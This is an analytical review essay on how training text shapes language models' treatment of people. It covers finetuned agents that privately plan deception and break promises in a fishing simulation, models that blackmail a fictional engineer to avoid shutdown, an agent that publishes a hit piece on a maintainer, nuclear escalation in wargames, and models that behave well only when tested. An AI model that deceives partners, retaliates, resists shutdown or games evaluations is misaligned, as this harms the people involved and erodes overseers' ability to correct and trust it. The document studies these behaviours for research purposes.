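Distrust alone could explain the large first catch. A fisherman who expects his neighbours to empty the lake has good reason to take what he can now, even if he would prefer to share. But distrust doesn't explain why the antisocial agent kept cheating partners who had kept their word. In all 15 Qwen runs, it privately planned in the first month to mislead the others, and after promising a limit, it exceeded that limit the next month 82% of the time. In one run, it chose a catch just above the agreed limit because it could easily explain the excess away as an oversight.

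The pattern extended beyond the lake. The antisocial model chose manipulative answers on 96% of items in a test of Machiavellianism, compared with 22% for the original model. It also gave more help with malicious requests, scoring 0.27 on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full assistance), while the original model scored 0.03. The antisocial model recognised nearly all of these requests as malicious, so suspicion alone doesn't explain why it helped with them more often.

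Kumar and colleagues tested several other explanations. Filtering out descriptions of AI behaviour left the documents with much the same effect in the simulation. Agents trained on the filtered documents overfished in the first month of all 15 runs, planned to deceive the others in 10, and destroyed the lake every time. The filter missed some descriptions of assistants, so the test can't fully rule out their influence.

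Training on text about misaligned AI did not reproduce the profile. The resulting model endorsed the claims about exploitative users only 7.8% of the time, and none of its private plans in the simulation involved misleading anyone, though it ruined the lake in 10 of 15 runs. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the text hardly made the model misaligned. Its alignment score was 85 out of 100, about the same as the original model's 84, while the antisocial model scored 23.

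The control model trained on misfortune that was nobody's fault also showed little suspicion, mentioning manipulation in only 4% of its descriptions of users. But the researchers couldn't use it to test whether gloom caused the overfishing, because it answered the simulation's prompts with long sad stories that often included no catch figure.

The researchers also looked for a change of character inside the model. The internal difference between the prosocial and antisocial models matched a contrast between caregivers and altruists on one side and saboteurs and spies on the other. Steering a model along this combined direction changed the amounts it sent by at most $0.09, and moderate steering along emotion-related directions also had little effect. These results make it less likely that the antisocial documents merely activated a villainous character the model already had, but a character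 change could involve directions the researchers didn't test.

Alternatively, the belief itself may have led to the imitation. In the simulation, the model plays a fisherman called Luke. If it has learned that people generally deceive each other for advantage, a deceitful Luke is a realistic portrayal of a person. In one run, the model wrote in its private notes that breaking the agreement was justified because everyone there was after an unfair advantage, which is close to what the training documents claimed about AI users. This would not explain why the model helped with malicious requests, since it was answering those as an assistant. In that role, it may have come to treat exploitation as the normal purpose of its work.

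A model could therefore learn suspicion without learning to exploit people, but these documents taught both. They presented exploitation as what nearly everyone does, and they showed no honest person dealing with it. A useful comparison would be to train a model on documents that describe the same frauds from the point of view of a bank clerk who notices them and protects the customer. If that model became wary but remained honest, it would show that suspicion can be separated from exploitation.

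### From usage reports to the next model

AI companies publish reports on how people use their assistants, and separate ones on fraud and other misuse. Journalists and users add their own accounts. Much of this text will end up in the training data of later models, which may then treat their users differently, and people will write about that too. Kumar and colleagues say this feedback loop is now forming.

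An AI system's false belief that users lie could lead them to lie. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant what dose of a painkiller is fatal, because she wants to store the drug safely, and the assistant treats her as a poisoner. Next time she says she is writing a detective novel. The company's analysts notice the lie, and their next report includes a rise in deceptive requests. A model trained on that report will have more evidence that users lie, although the earlier model's suspicion caused the lie.

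Misuse reports also leave out most of what people do with AI. If a company reports closing 500 fraudulent accounts, readers need to know whether it had a thousand users or a hundred million to judge how suspicious an assistant should be. Reports on ordinary usage provide some balance, since they mostly describe people writing emails and fixing code.

Nobody has observed the whole loop. The experiment covers only the step from documents to a model's behaviour, and its documents were far more one-sided than real reporting. The researchers also finetuned models that had already been through post-training, so the results don't show whether a social prior from pretraining would survive the later stages. A rough comparison of OLMo at different stages suggests it might change. An early version, after a little conversational training, mostly attributed AI use to completing tasks, while the finished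 version emphasised personal goals. The 1% result is still concerning because it suggests a small amount of consistent text can shift how a model describes its users.

### When distrust is warranted

Some people do lie to AI systems, and an assistant that trusts everybody will be easy to exploit. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, point out that people routinely consider whether a speaker's motives are benevolent or self-serving when deciding what to believe, and argue that language models must do the same. An agent shopping for a washing machine should give less weight to the manufacturer's praise than to a repairer's complaint. If training removed all knowledge of why sellers exaggerate, the agent would waste its user's money.

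The trust game also gives some evidence that distrust can be useful. When the other person had repeatedly kept nearly everything, the antisocial model was the only one of the three in the table to send almost nothing, so it protected its money better than the prosocial and original models did.

The antisocial model's suspicion was much less useful in conversation. The other models already identified bad intent in at least 87% of malicious requests. If 1,000 of every million requests were malicious, the antisocial model would catch at most 130 more than the others, even if it recognised every one. It would also wrongly suspect about 780,000 honest users, compared with at most 20,000 for the other models. And because it was more likely to help with malicious requests, catching more of them would not have protected anyone.

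Even the 20,000 would far outnumber the 1,000 malicious users. Slight suspicion therefore usually justifies asking a question or limiting the help, and seldom justifies refusing. The right amount of caution also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. An assistant might reasonably check the credentials of someone asking to transfer a company's funds, even if nearly everyone who asks is honest, but it has no reason to check those of someone who wants a birthday poem.

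Distrust is warranted when it starts from a realistic estimate of how many people mean harm and changes with evidence about the particular person. The antisocial model's distrust met neither condition when it handled requests. The prosocial model handled requests better, but it sent money to someone who had cheated ten times in a row. A good pharmacist, for example, has seen forged prescriptions and knows what they look like. She checks the doctor's signature on an unusual prescription and, if it is genuine, hands over the medicine without treating the customer as a suspect.

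## Nurturing and care

A pharmacist might check an unusual prescription because the law requires it, because she fears losing her licence, or because she doesn't want the pills to hurt the customer. Only the last motive is care, which is concern for another person's good for its own sake. The motives can lead to different actions when no rule applies. If the customer has arthritis and can't open the childproof cap, no regulation requires her to find him another bottle, but she will if she cares whether he gets his medicine. An AI system is caring in this sense if it chooses between actions by how they affect the person, even when nobody has asked it to and nobody is checking. Calling it caring doesn't imply that it has feelings.

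Writers on care don't share a definition. Slaughter (2023) complains that the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who has done much to revive the subject, never defines the word. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, first uses it broadly, for anything that matters to someone. In that sense, a drug cartel cares about its operation as much as a medical charity does. Rousse then narrows the meaning by adding ethical conditions such as respect for autonomy. The narrower meaning is more useful for asking how an assistant treats people.

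### A swim and a café

Whether a refusal is an act of care depends on the motive behind it. Suppose a nine-year-old begs to swim in the river the day after heavy rain, and her father says no. His refusal is care if he is worried about the current, but not if he just wants to finish the newspaper. The refusal alone doesn't show which motive he has, though taking her to the pool on Saturday would be a good sign. Care doesn't require him to obey her or flatter her about her swimming, and his tone may be sharp if she has asked three times. It also takes more than seeing how disappointed she is, because an older cousin who wanted her to take the blame for a broken window could read her feelings just as well and use them to manipulate her.

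Suppose a man tells an assistant that he is putting his redundancy money into a board-game café, will sign a ten-year lease on Friday, and wants help with the announcement. He plainly hopes to hear that the plan is good. An obedient assistant writes the announcement, a warm one adds congratulations, and a flattering one praises his business sense. An emotionally perceptive one notices that he is nervous and could use that to calm him down or to make him think. A caring one tells him that his money will run out long before the lease ends and asks whether the landlord would accept a break clause. It then writes the announcement if he still wants it.

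The assistant does not have the authority over the man that the father has over his daughter. The writer Brian Christian, whose work Rousse summarises, stresses that carers often act against what someone wants in the moment to serve their wider good. With a competent adult, this mostly means saying something unwelcome and then leaving the decision to him. Without that limit, care would be an excuse for machines to run people's lives. Coldness does not prove care. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the antisocial model avoided flattering a woman, but it did so by wrongly accusing her of manipulating her husband.

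### Hinton's argument for maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants developers to build care into AI on a much larger scale. He proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts" at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, as reported by Egan, in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*. He has restated the proposal several times since, most recently in Tenerife in October 2026. The argument has four steps:

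1. AI systems will become much more intelligent than people.
2. People will then be unable to keep them submissive.
3. The only known case of a much less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, and it works because she cares about the baby.
4. Developers should therefore build AI systems that care more about people than about themselves.

In Las Vegas, Hinton estimated that human-level AI was between five and twenty years away. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that in Tenerife he thought it more than possible that AI would do almost any intellectual task much better than people within a decade. The researcher Tim Dettmers disagrees, according to BetaKit's report on an earlier talk by Hinton in Toronto. He thinks physical limits on computing infrastructure will get in the way. The case for care doesn't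 depend entirely on who is right, because an assistant already has more information about commercial leases than the man with the café, and he can't easily tell whether its advice is in his interest.

For the second step, Hinton compares future AI systems to an adult who can get a three-year-old to do anything by offering sweets. In TMTPost's interview *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he doesn't expect an off switch to help, because a system much better at persuasion than people would only need to talk to whoever guards the switch.

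Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton was proposing "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years". midian182 reports in *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* that LeCun wants to hardwire AI systems so that they can only pursue objectives people give them, within guardrails. He describes these as "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans", and considers two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy. LeCun overstates their agreement, because Hinton expects submission to fail.

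Hinton's objection to submission may also apply to care, however. If a clever system can get round a rule requiring obedience, it could presumably get round one requiring care. Hinton answers that a caring system wouldn't want to, but a system that really wanted to obey wouldn't want to get round its rule either. He seems to be unfairly comparing obedience imposed from outside with care that is part of the system's own motives. A better reason to prefer care is that orders can be mistaken or malicious. A perfectly obedient system would follow them anyway, while a caring one would have some reason to refuse an order to hurt people.

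The third step uses "control" in a weak sense. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but she decides whether it gets milk, medicine or a trip to hospital, and it has no say in where the family lives. That much influence would not satisfy people who want to govern themselves. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, told CNN, "I think that's the wrong way to frame it." She called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody "should be asked or should choose to let go of our dignity". She did not explain in that reply how people would keep their agency if Hinton is right about the first two steps.

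Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI and now heads the alignment company Softmax, suggested at the same conference that people form collaborative relationships with AI instead of trying to instil human values in it. But collaboration usually lasts only while each side has something to offer. In repeated-game models of cooperation, a player keeps cooperating because it would lose a lot if its partner left. An AI system that no longer needed people would lose little by abandoning them. Hinton probably chose a baby as his example because a baby has nothing to trade.

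Mothers also vary more than the argument allows. Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points out that many women feel no immediate bond with a newborn and that the bond often develops over time. She quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who traces the idea of an innate tenderness, "ready to go at the flip of a switch", to men who were selling an image of motherhood. Hinton said only that "most" caring AI systems would want to keep their maternal instinct. He told TMTPost that other AI mothers would have to restrain a rogue one, since people couldn't. The caring systems would then have to be collectively stronger than the rogue one, which the analogy doesn't guarantee.

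Even a devoted mother may be a poor model for AI, because she puts her own child first. An assistant that cared about one user in that way might help that user jump the queue for a kidney. Hinton wants AI to care about humanity as a whole, which a mother's love for one baby doesn't exemplify. Nurses and teachers are closer examples, since they look after many people whose needs conflict.

### Building it in

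The fourth step raises the question that matters most for systems trained on text, which is whether reading about mothers can produce a mother's concern. Hinton attributes that concern to evolution, which made a mother unable to bear her baby's crying and rewarded her with hormones for looking after it. Nobody has shown that reading about mothers can do the same. He said in Las Vegas that he didn't know how to do it technically, and in Toronto he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers still have no reliable method.

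The objection about mothers who bond slowly gives Hinton some support here, because it suggests that people acquire part of their concern through looking after someone. Gopnik goes further with her claim, which Early Childhood Matters asks her about, that parents' love for their children grows out of looking after them, and not the other way round. Slaughter thinks the claim is important but says the biological studies are too early to support such bold causal claims. If Gopnik is right, feeding and comforting a baby changes a parent partly through chemistry that evolution had already prepared. A language model that learns to predict a bedtime scene has no such chemistry. Training does change its parameters, though, and stories about helpers who turn on rude people did change how an assistant treated rude users. Anything that produces care in a language model must therefore work differently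 from a mother's hormones, and it remains open whether training can produce it.

Hinton also expects that a caring AI system able to rewrite its own code would choose to keep caring. He said in Tenerife that a mother woken by crying may wish she could sleep, but she wouldn't give up the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is a good argument about a system that already cares enough, but one whose care is weak or aimed at slightly the wrong thing would preserve that flaw too. Testing might not reveal the flaw. In the same talk, Hinton warned of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests, in which AI systems recognise an evaluation and behave well until it is over.

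### Gopnik's account of caregiving

In Hinton's analogy, a mother protects a baby who never grows up, but Gopnik, who studies how children learn, sees the child's growing up as the purpose of care. *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* contrasts care with the usual theories of cooperation, in which independent people trade their interests for mutual benefit. A father with a helpless infant instead extends his own interests to include the child's and expects nothing in return.

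Caring about the other player can change how someone plays the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player values each of the other player's points at w of her own. If the other cooperates, she gets 3 + 3w by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when w is two thirds or more. If the other defects, she gets 5w by cooperating and 1 + w by defecting, so a w of one quarter is enough. A player with w above two thirds therefore always cooperates, even in a single round with a stranger, whereas a selfish player needs the prospect of future rounds. But she also keeps cooperating with someone who always defects, so an agent that cares about its user should not care equally about someone who is overcharging that user.

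The formula treats the other person's good as a fixed number of points, which leaves out what Gopnik considers the hardest part. Children don't yet know what they will want, and adults often want incompatible things. Gopnik, for example, wants to write her column but can't stop scrolling through bad news. A carer has to pass on what earlier generations learned and still leave room for the child to reject it. Teachers and therapists face the same problem when they help people form their own goals. Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, adds that care usually grows out of particular close relationships, and so fits badly with moral theories based on impartial rules or contracts.

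She takes this to imply almost the reverse of Hinton's proposal for AI. If truly autonomous artificial agents ever appear, people will have to look after them and help them develop goals, as parents do. She doesn't think today's language models are such agents. In a talk described by the John Templeton Foundation, she compared them to the soup in the folk tale, which travellers claim to make from stones while the villagers supply the real ingredients. On this view, a kind sentence from an assistant comes from what people contributed. She said she would reconsider if a system explored the outside world by itself and changed its mind because of what it found.

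Her account also clarifies a common fear about helpful machines. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned of human enfeeblement, in which people hand over so much work that they become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Christian sees this as the result of bad caregiving, much like spoiling a child. Rousse argues that people could stop finding things worth doing, as well as lose their skills. In Rousse's terms, current systems cater to people by supplying whatever they ask for, when they ought to help people work out what matters to them and commit to it.

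Rousse's examples include letting AI write one's messages and arguments. A person who has to put into words a vague sense that something is wrong at work may discover what the complaint is, and a finished draft takes away that chance. This argument is convincing for a letter to an estranged brother, but much less so for a letter to the electricity company or for a dyslexic user who knows exactly what he wants to say. An assistant that made everyone struggle for their own good would be as overbearing as one that never let anyone try. The caring response depends on whether the person wants to develop the ability or only wants the result, and an assistant can usually find out by asking. Hinton's mothers needn't be smothering either, since one of his slides in Toronto said that they should want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential".

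### Raising a machine like a child

Whether people can act as parents to AI depends partly on whether a machine would respond to parenting. *Nature < Nurture for AIs* argues that training data and training procedure matter more than the machinery. Viteri bases this argument on what he calls functionality. Successful AI systems have converged on much the same design, and accurate networks tend to form the same concepts. Since values are built out of concepts, the same pressures should push capable minds towards similar values. Viteri suggests that even octopuses would have fairly human values by the time they invented modern AI, because they would first have needed factories, supply chains and cooperation on a huge scale.

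Viteri admits that this argument has a gap, since a civilisation bent on making paperclips might also coordinate very well internally. Petrol stations that fix prices also coordinate well, at their customers' expense. Viteri also does not expect good values to develop in time. Because computers are so fast, an AI may become smart before it becomes wise, and might later regret having killed people in its teenage years. Viteri therefore argues that researchers should act as "good parents" and find out which kinds of training produce kind and wise people.

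*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the opposing case. Children respond to kindness and lectures about fairness because human brains are disposed to do so. The Soviet Union tried to educate people into perfect selflessness and failed, even though it was working with human brains. An AI system has a different structure and origin, so the same lessons could have quite different results. On this view, training an AI to imitate humans doesn't remove the difference, because an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk.

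Some of Viteri's readers made a related point about the word "childhood". Children play with each other because they want to, but a chess program living with the same loving family would learn only chess. A child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, while a system trained only to predict speech learns when other people are likely to say it. Similarly, such a system can learn exactly when a caring friend would say "you should get some sleep", even if its behaviour doesn't depend on whether anyone sleeps.

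The experiments on stories partly support both sides. A few thousand stories were enough to change an assistant's conduct, so Viteri is right that training text can have a large effect. The drunkenness analogy is also weaker for conduct than for a bodily state, because a model that recommends honey for an eight-month-old endangers the baby even if it is only imitating a saboteur. But the experiments also suggest that these systems don't learn as children do. A child isn't more likely to pick up an adviser's habits because of the university named on his coffee mug, and she doesn't start acting like Hitler after learning 90 harmless facts about a man's tastes. Intuitions from raising children are therefore an unreliable guide to what a model will learn from a given training set.

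Parenting is an even riskier guide to loosening control over an AI. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) proposes aligning an AI firmly at first and gradually loosening the alignment as it develops, the way parents give a child more freedom. Parents can do this partly because a teenager's mistakes are mostly small and other people have raised teenagers before. Neither is true of the first AI system that is more capable than its developers.

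### A network that learns to bring water

When Hinton was asked in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, he answered, "Not really." Balogh (2026) quotes this exchange in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* and then attempts a small version of the proposal. Balogh combines the two pictures of parenthood, starting from the idea that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. A "mother" network trains a "child" network in an invented world where a few people sometimes get thirsty. The child can earn rewards from its own task or bring someone water, and it must serve each request within two steps. Sometimes the water is poisoned and the child has to replace it first.

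While the mother is present, she stops any harmful action and substitutes a correct one. The child meanwhile learns a grade between 0 and 1 for each action, which measures how acceptable the action is for the person affected. When an action affects several people, the lowest grade counts, so the child can't make up for poisoning Béla by being kind to Anna. The grade has to take account of what happens next, as the case of poisoned water with two steps left shows:

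| Action | Grade for the immediate result | Grade including what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Give the water | 0 | 0 |
| Do its own task | 1 | 0.2 |
| Do a faster version of its own task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 |

Doing its own task hurts nobody at that moment, but it leaves too little time to replace the water and serve the request. A veto then removes every action graded below 0.5, so the child replaces the water. (If every action falls below 0.5, it must choose among the highest-graded ones.)

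A veto works better than making care one consideration among others. If the child instead multiplied each action's value to itself by the grade, and its own task was worth 6 and replacing the water 1, the task would score 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 and win. The veto rules out the task however much it is worth. This is a precise version of Hinton's demand that AI care more about people than about itself. Balogh also proves that a learner whose goal and inputs don't depend on what happens to the other person will learn the same behaviour however harm is defined, so care has to come from something other than that goal and those inputs.

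After the mother left, protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. In a second world, where the child prepares a reply before speaking, they completed all 270 episodes without a harmful word. With training only on what the child did, the mother's judgements looked almost perfect on the child's usual behaviour but were wrong by 13 to 27% over all possible actions. The errors persisted until Balogh had her also judge actions the child hadn't chosen. Stories about kind people may have the same gap, since they mostly show what somebody did and leave out the tempting alternatives.

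The results depend heavily on what Balogh supplied. Balogh fixed the definition of harm in advance and gave the child each situation as one of 27 ready-made types, so the child never had to work out what a person needed from their words. Working that out is most of the problem in the case of the man with the café. Balogh also has no general result on Hinton's most hopeful claim, that the child would choose to keep the mechanism. The study did not measure whether the child had become more capable than its mother.

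Balogh argues that *To Kill a Mockingbird* can show a reader what hurts people and how one might be good to them, but that the conviction that other people's troubles matter at all usually comes from a parent. Balogh's network reads no text, but the distinction applies to systems that do. Pretraining clearly supplies the first kind of knowledge. It is harder to tell from the language-model experiments whether it also supplies anything like that conviction. *Story Imprinting* found that an assistant could learn to prefer or avoid emotional-support tasks, but liking such tasks doesn't make it good at protecting anyone. Its polite stories didn't reduce harmful advice to rude users, although the original model gave so little of it that there was almost no room for improvement. The prosocial documents used by Kumar and colleagues were about kind users, not kind advisers.

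A more direct test would separate care from tone. Researchers could write four sets of stories about advisers who are either warm or blunt, and who either protect the other person's interests or tell them what they want to hear. They would finetune an assistant on each set, test it with users like the man with the café, and score separately how kind the reply sounds and whether it mentions the lease. If both sets of stories about warm advisers produced assistants that congratulated him and didn't mention the lease, the models would have learned manners rather than care. If the stories about blunt but protective advisers produced assistants that warned him and still helped with the announcement, that would be better evidence that text can teach care.

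## Conflict, retaliation and self-preservation

An assistant that has learned to protect its user may still behave badly towards someone who gets in its way. Human writing has many examples of people doing this, in different ways and for different reasons. Suppose two gardeners enter marrows in a village show. If one feeds his marrow until it outgrows hers, he is competing within the rules. If he loses and tells everyone that she bought hers at a supermarket, he is retaliating, which means harming someone because of what they did. If she then reports his shed to the council and he poisons her beans, they are escalating, since each reply does more harm than the last. If the show's secretary hides the minutes after hearing that the committee wants to abolish his post, he is trying to keep his position, though nobody has wronged him. The equivalent in an AI system is self-preservation.

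AI systems have behaved in all four ways, at least in tests. They may have learned this from text about people or about hostile machines. Developers may also have taught them by accident, by rewarding success at tasks where ruthlessness helped.

### Competing within the rules

Competition is the least worrying of the four, because the rules limit the harm and the other players have accepted them. A user who asks for a chess opponent wants one that tries to win. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises earlier tournaments in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited partners who kept cooperating, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when opponents exploited them, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to each opponent. The models' written reasons included how long the game would last and the other player's apparent strategy.

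The models probably learned this way of thinking from human text, since researchers have published about such tournaments for decades. The differences between the models more likely come from post-training, as with cooperation.

### A rejected contribution

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a change to its code. Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request because the project only accepts new code if a human can show that they understand it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he recounts that the agent then looked through his past contributions and published a blog post about him. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, claimed that he feared AI would make him worthless, and presented invented details as facts. In a second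 post, it listed lessons from the affair, including "Fight back".

The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints Shambaugh's follow-up, which contains the operator's account and the instruction file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. Nothing in the file mentioned attacking anyone. The operator claimed to have sent only replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and not to have read the post before it appeared.

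Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. His evidence that the agent acted without direction includes 59 hours of continuous activity and research too fast for a person to have done by hand.

If the agent did act alone, the form of its revenge came from people. One reader commented that the post followed a generic "callout" format, common online, in which an aggrieved person publicly exposes someone's conduct. The agent also cast itself as an underdog fighting a gatekeeper. In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) argue that models absorb such roles from human storytelling, but they review other people's experiments and concede that later training makes the source hard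 to establish.

The source of the motive is less clear. The experiments on stories about insulted helpers showed that text can teach an assistant to turn on rude users, but Shambaugh had not been rude. The agent called itself a god and had been instructed never to stand down, which could have been enough to select a character who takes rejection badly. The post may not have been revenge in the strict sense. Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code, which would make the attack a means of finishing its task. Distinguishing the two motives would require testing whether an agent still attacks a reviewer when doing so cannot get the code accepted. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so nobody can link the attack to one model's training.

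### Hostile stories in a conversation

The agent's instructions may have changed over time. They included an invitation for the agent to edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and Shambaugh thinks what it read there may have influenced its edits.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, gave several models long stories about bullying, betrayal and unfair institutions, then asked them questions from a standard test of moral judgement. Accuracy fell by 12% to 31% on average, and first-person stories had more effect than third-person ones. In one illustration, a student tells an AI counsellor that classmates mock him. The counsellor would normally encourage him to talk to a teacher or his parents, but after reading the stories it suggests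 that he stop expecting help from others.

Stories about bullying and abandonment mainly made the models' responses fatalistic and less empathetic, while those about corruption made them cynical about institutions. A long, distracting text can lower a model's accuracy whatever it is about, but distraction alone would not explain why the effects differed with the kind of story.

Reading a story in a conversation does not change a model's parameters, and a new conversation starts without the story. The experiment shows that a model can produce bleak advice when the preceding text makes it fitting, but not what made the model able to do so or how often it would do so unprompted. An agent that keeps notes, however, can carry the effects of its reading into later sessions without any training. If it reads a hostile thread on Monday and writes "don't let them push you around" in its instructions,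 it will still be reading that line on Friday.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

People often escalate because each side sees its own last move as a fair response and the other's as an attack. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries to test whether they also escalate. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models in that study escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

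Payne's 2026 simulations are longer and use newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

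No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing badly. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It won none of the open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. Claude's deception depended on the stakes. When they were low, it did what it had announced 84% of the time, and its opponents learned to trust it. At higher levels of conflict, it usually went further than it had announced.

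The simulation's design encouraged some of this. Payne assigned the models roles, including a leader known for being unpredictable, and in one scenario told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. A model that portrays characters well should portray that leader as reckless, much as a peaceful novelist would. Payne also compares the models with history instead of with people playing the same game. Human players who knew that no one would die might use the weapons too.

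Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version of each question five times. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because one study counts games and the other counts answers. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

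1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47.

A rate per answer that seems negligible could therefore bring nuclear weapons into almost half of all games. The deadlines, the assigned roles and the way each player reacted to the other presumably explain the remaining gap, from 47% to 95%.

A single answer is also a poor guide to what a model will do. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. The country the model was advising affected its answers more than extra sentences about a threat to that country's survival. Averaged over the models, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States.

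### Thinking about the bomb in Japanese

Payne suggests, but does not test, two explanations for why the models use nuclear weapons so readily. Their training data includes a large Cold War literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The differences between countries partly fit the first explanation, because the models cited each state's published policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But this shows only that the models had learned what the policies say.

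If models learn attitudes to nuclear weapons from what people write, the same model might behave differently in a language whose writers treat the subject differently. Touchent (2026) used this idea to examine the influence of text more directly. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models advise a fictional country called Alpha in the last round of a contest for resources. Alpha has nuclear weapons and its rival has none. In the most relevant version, Alpha is so far ahead that it will win without using them. The instructions state that Alpha's leaders expect to win, and never mention civilians or ethics.

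Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then varied the language of the instructions and the language in which the model had to reason. These are the launch rates, from 30 runs each:

| Language of the instructions | Had to reason in English | Had to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language the model reasoned in evidently had more effect than the language of the question, so mistranslated instructions can't explain the result. Telling the model to analyse the situation in English raised launches from 40% to 93%, which shows how unstable these choices are.

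Sonnet used moral terms such as "moral cost" in 80% of runs when it reasoned in Japanese, compared with 43% in English. Touchent points out that Japanese has a prefix, *hibaku*, for people and things irradiated by an atomic bomb, and that Japanese Wikipedia has an article about pianos that survived the bombing. No model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, though Japanese writing about the bomb may still have influenced them.

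The evidence for this cause is suggestive at best. Sonnet also stopped launching in French, so the change may have come from leaving English, although its reasons in French were more about excess than about victims. Gemini Pro 3.1 is better evidence of an effect specific to Japanese, since its launches fell from 53% to 13% in Japanese but rose to 100% in French and Portuguese. The other five models launched in most runs in every language, and four of them launched in nearly all. Touchent could not inspect the training data, and developers may also give a model different post-training in different languages. Still, the rules of the game cannot account for the same model choosing differently when the language changed.

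### Blackmail and science fiction

Most people will do a lot to stay alive, and many will also act to keep a job. In 2025 Anthropic published tests of whether AI systems would protect themselves in this way. Researchers placed models from several companies in fictional situations where the models could act on their own. Some models blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, for example by threatening to reveal an extramarital affair. Shambaugh notes that Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely.

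A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) suggested in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude mistook the test for the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI to do in one. They believe it "most likely learned" this expectation from science fiction. Anthropic blamed internet text "that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Ars Technica, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, 2026). At the time, Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so it barely covered how an agent with access to other people's email should behave.

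The first of Kutasov and colleagues' three main pieces of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the well-behaved Claude character offers some protection, and that the model falls back on worse behaviour without it. The result does not show where the worse behaviour came from. A model could have learned what a cornered AI does from novels, news reports about AI safety tests, or stories about cornered people.

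The second is that further training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems made the misconduct less common. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model can't have memorised the right answer from them. But a remedy can work without removing the cause. Good examples might help just as much if Claude had learned blackmail from office thrillers, or had worked out by itself that a threat would be effective.

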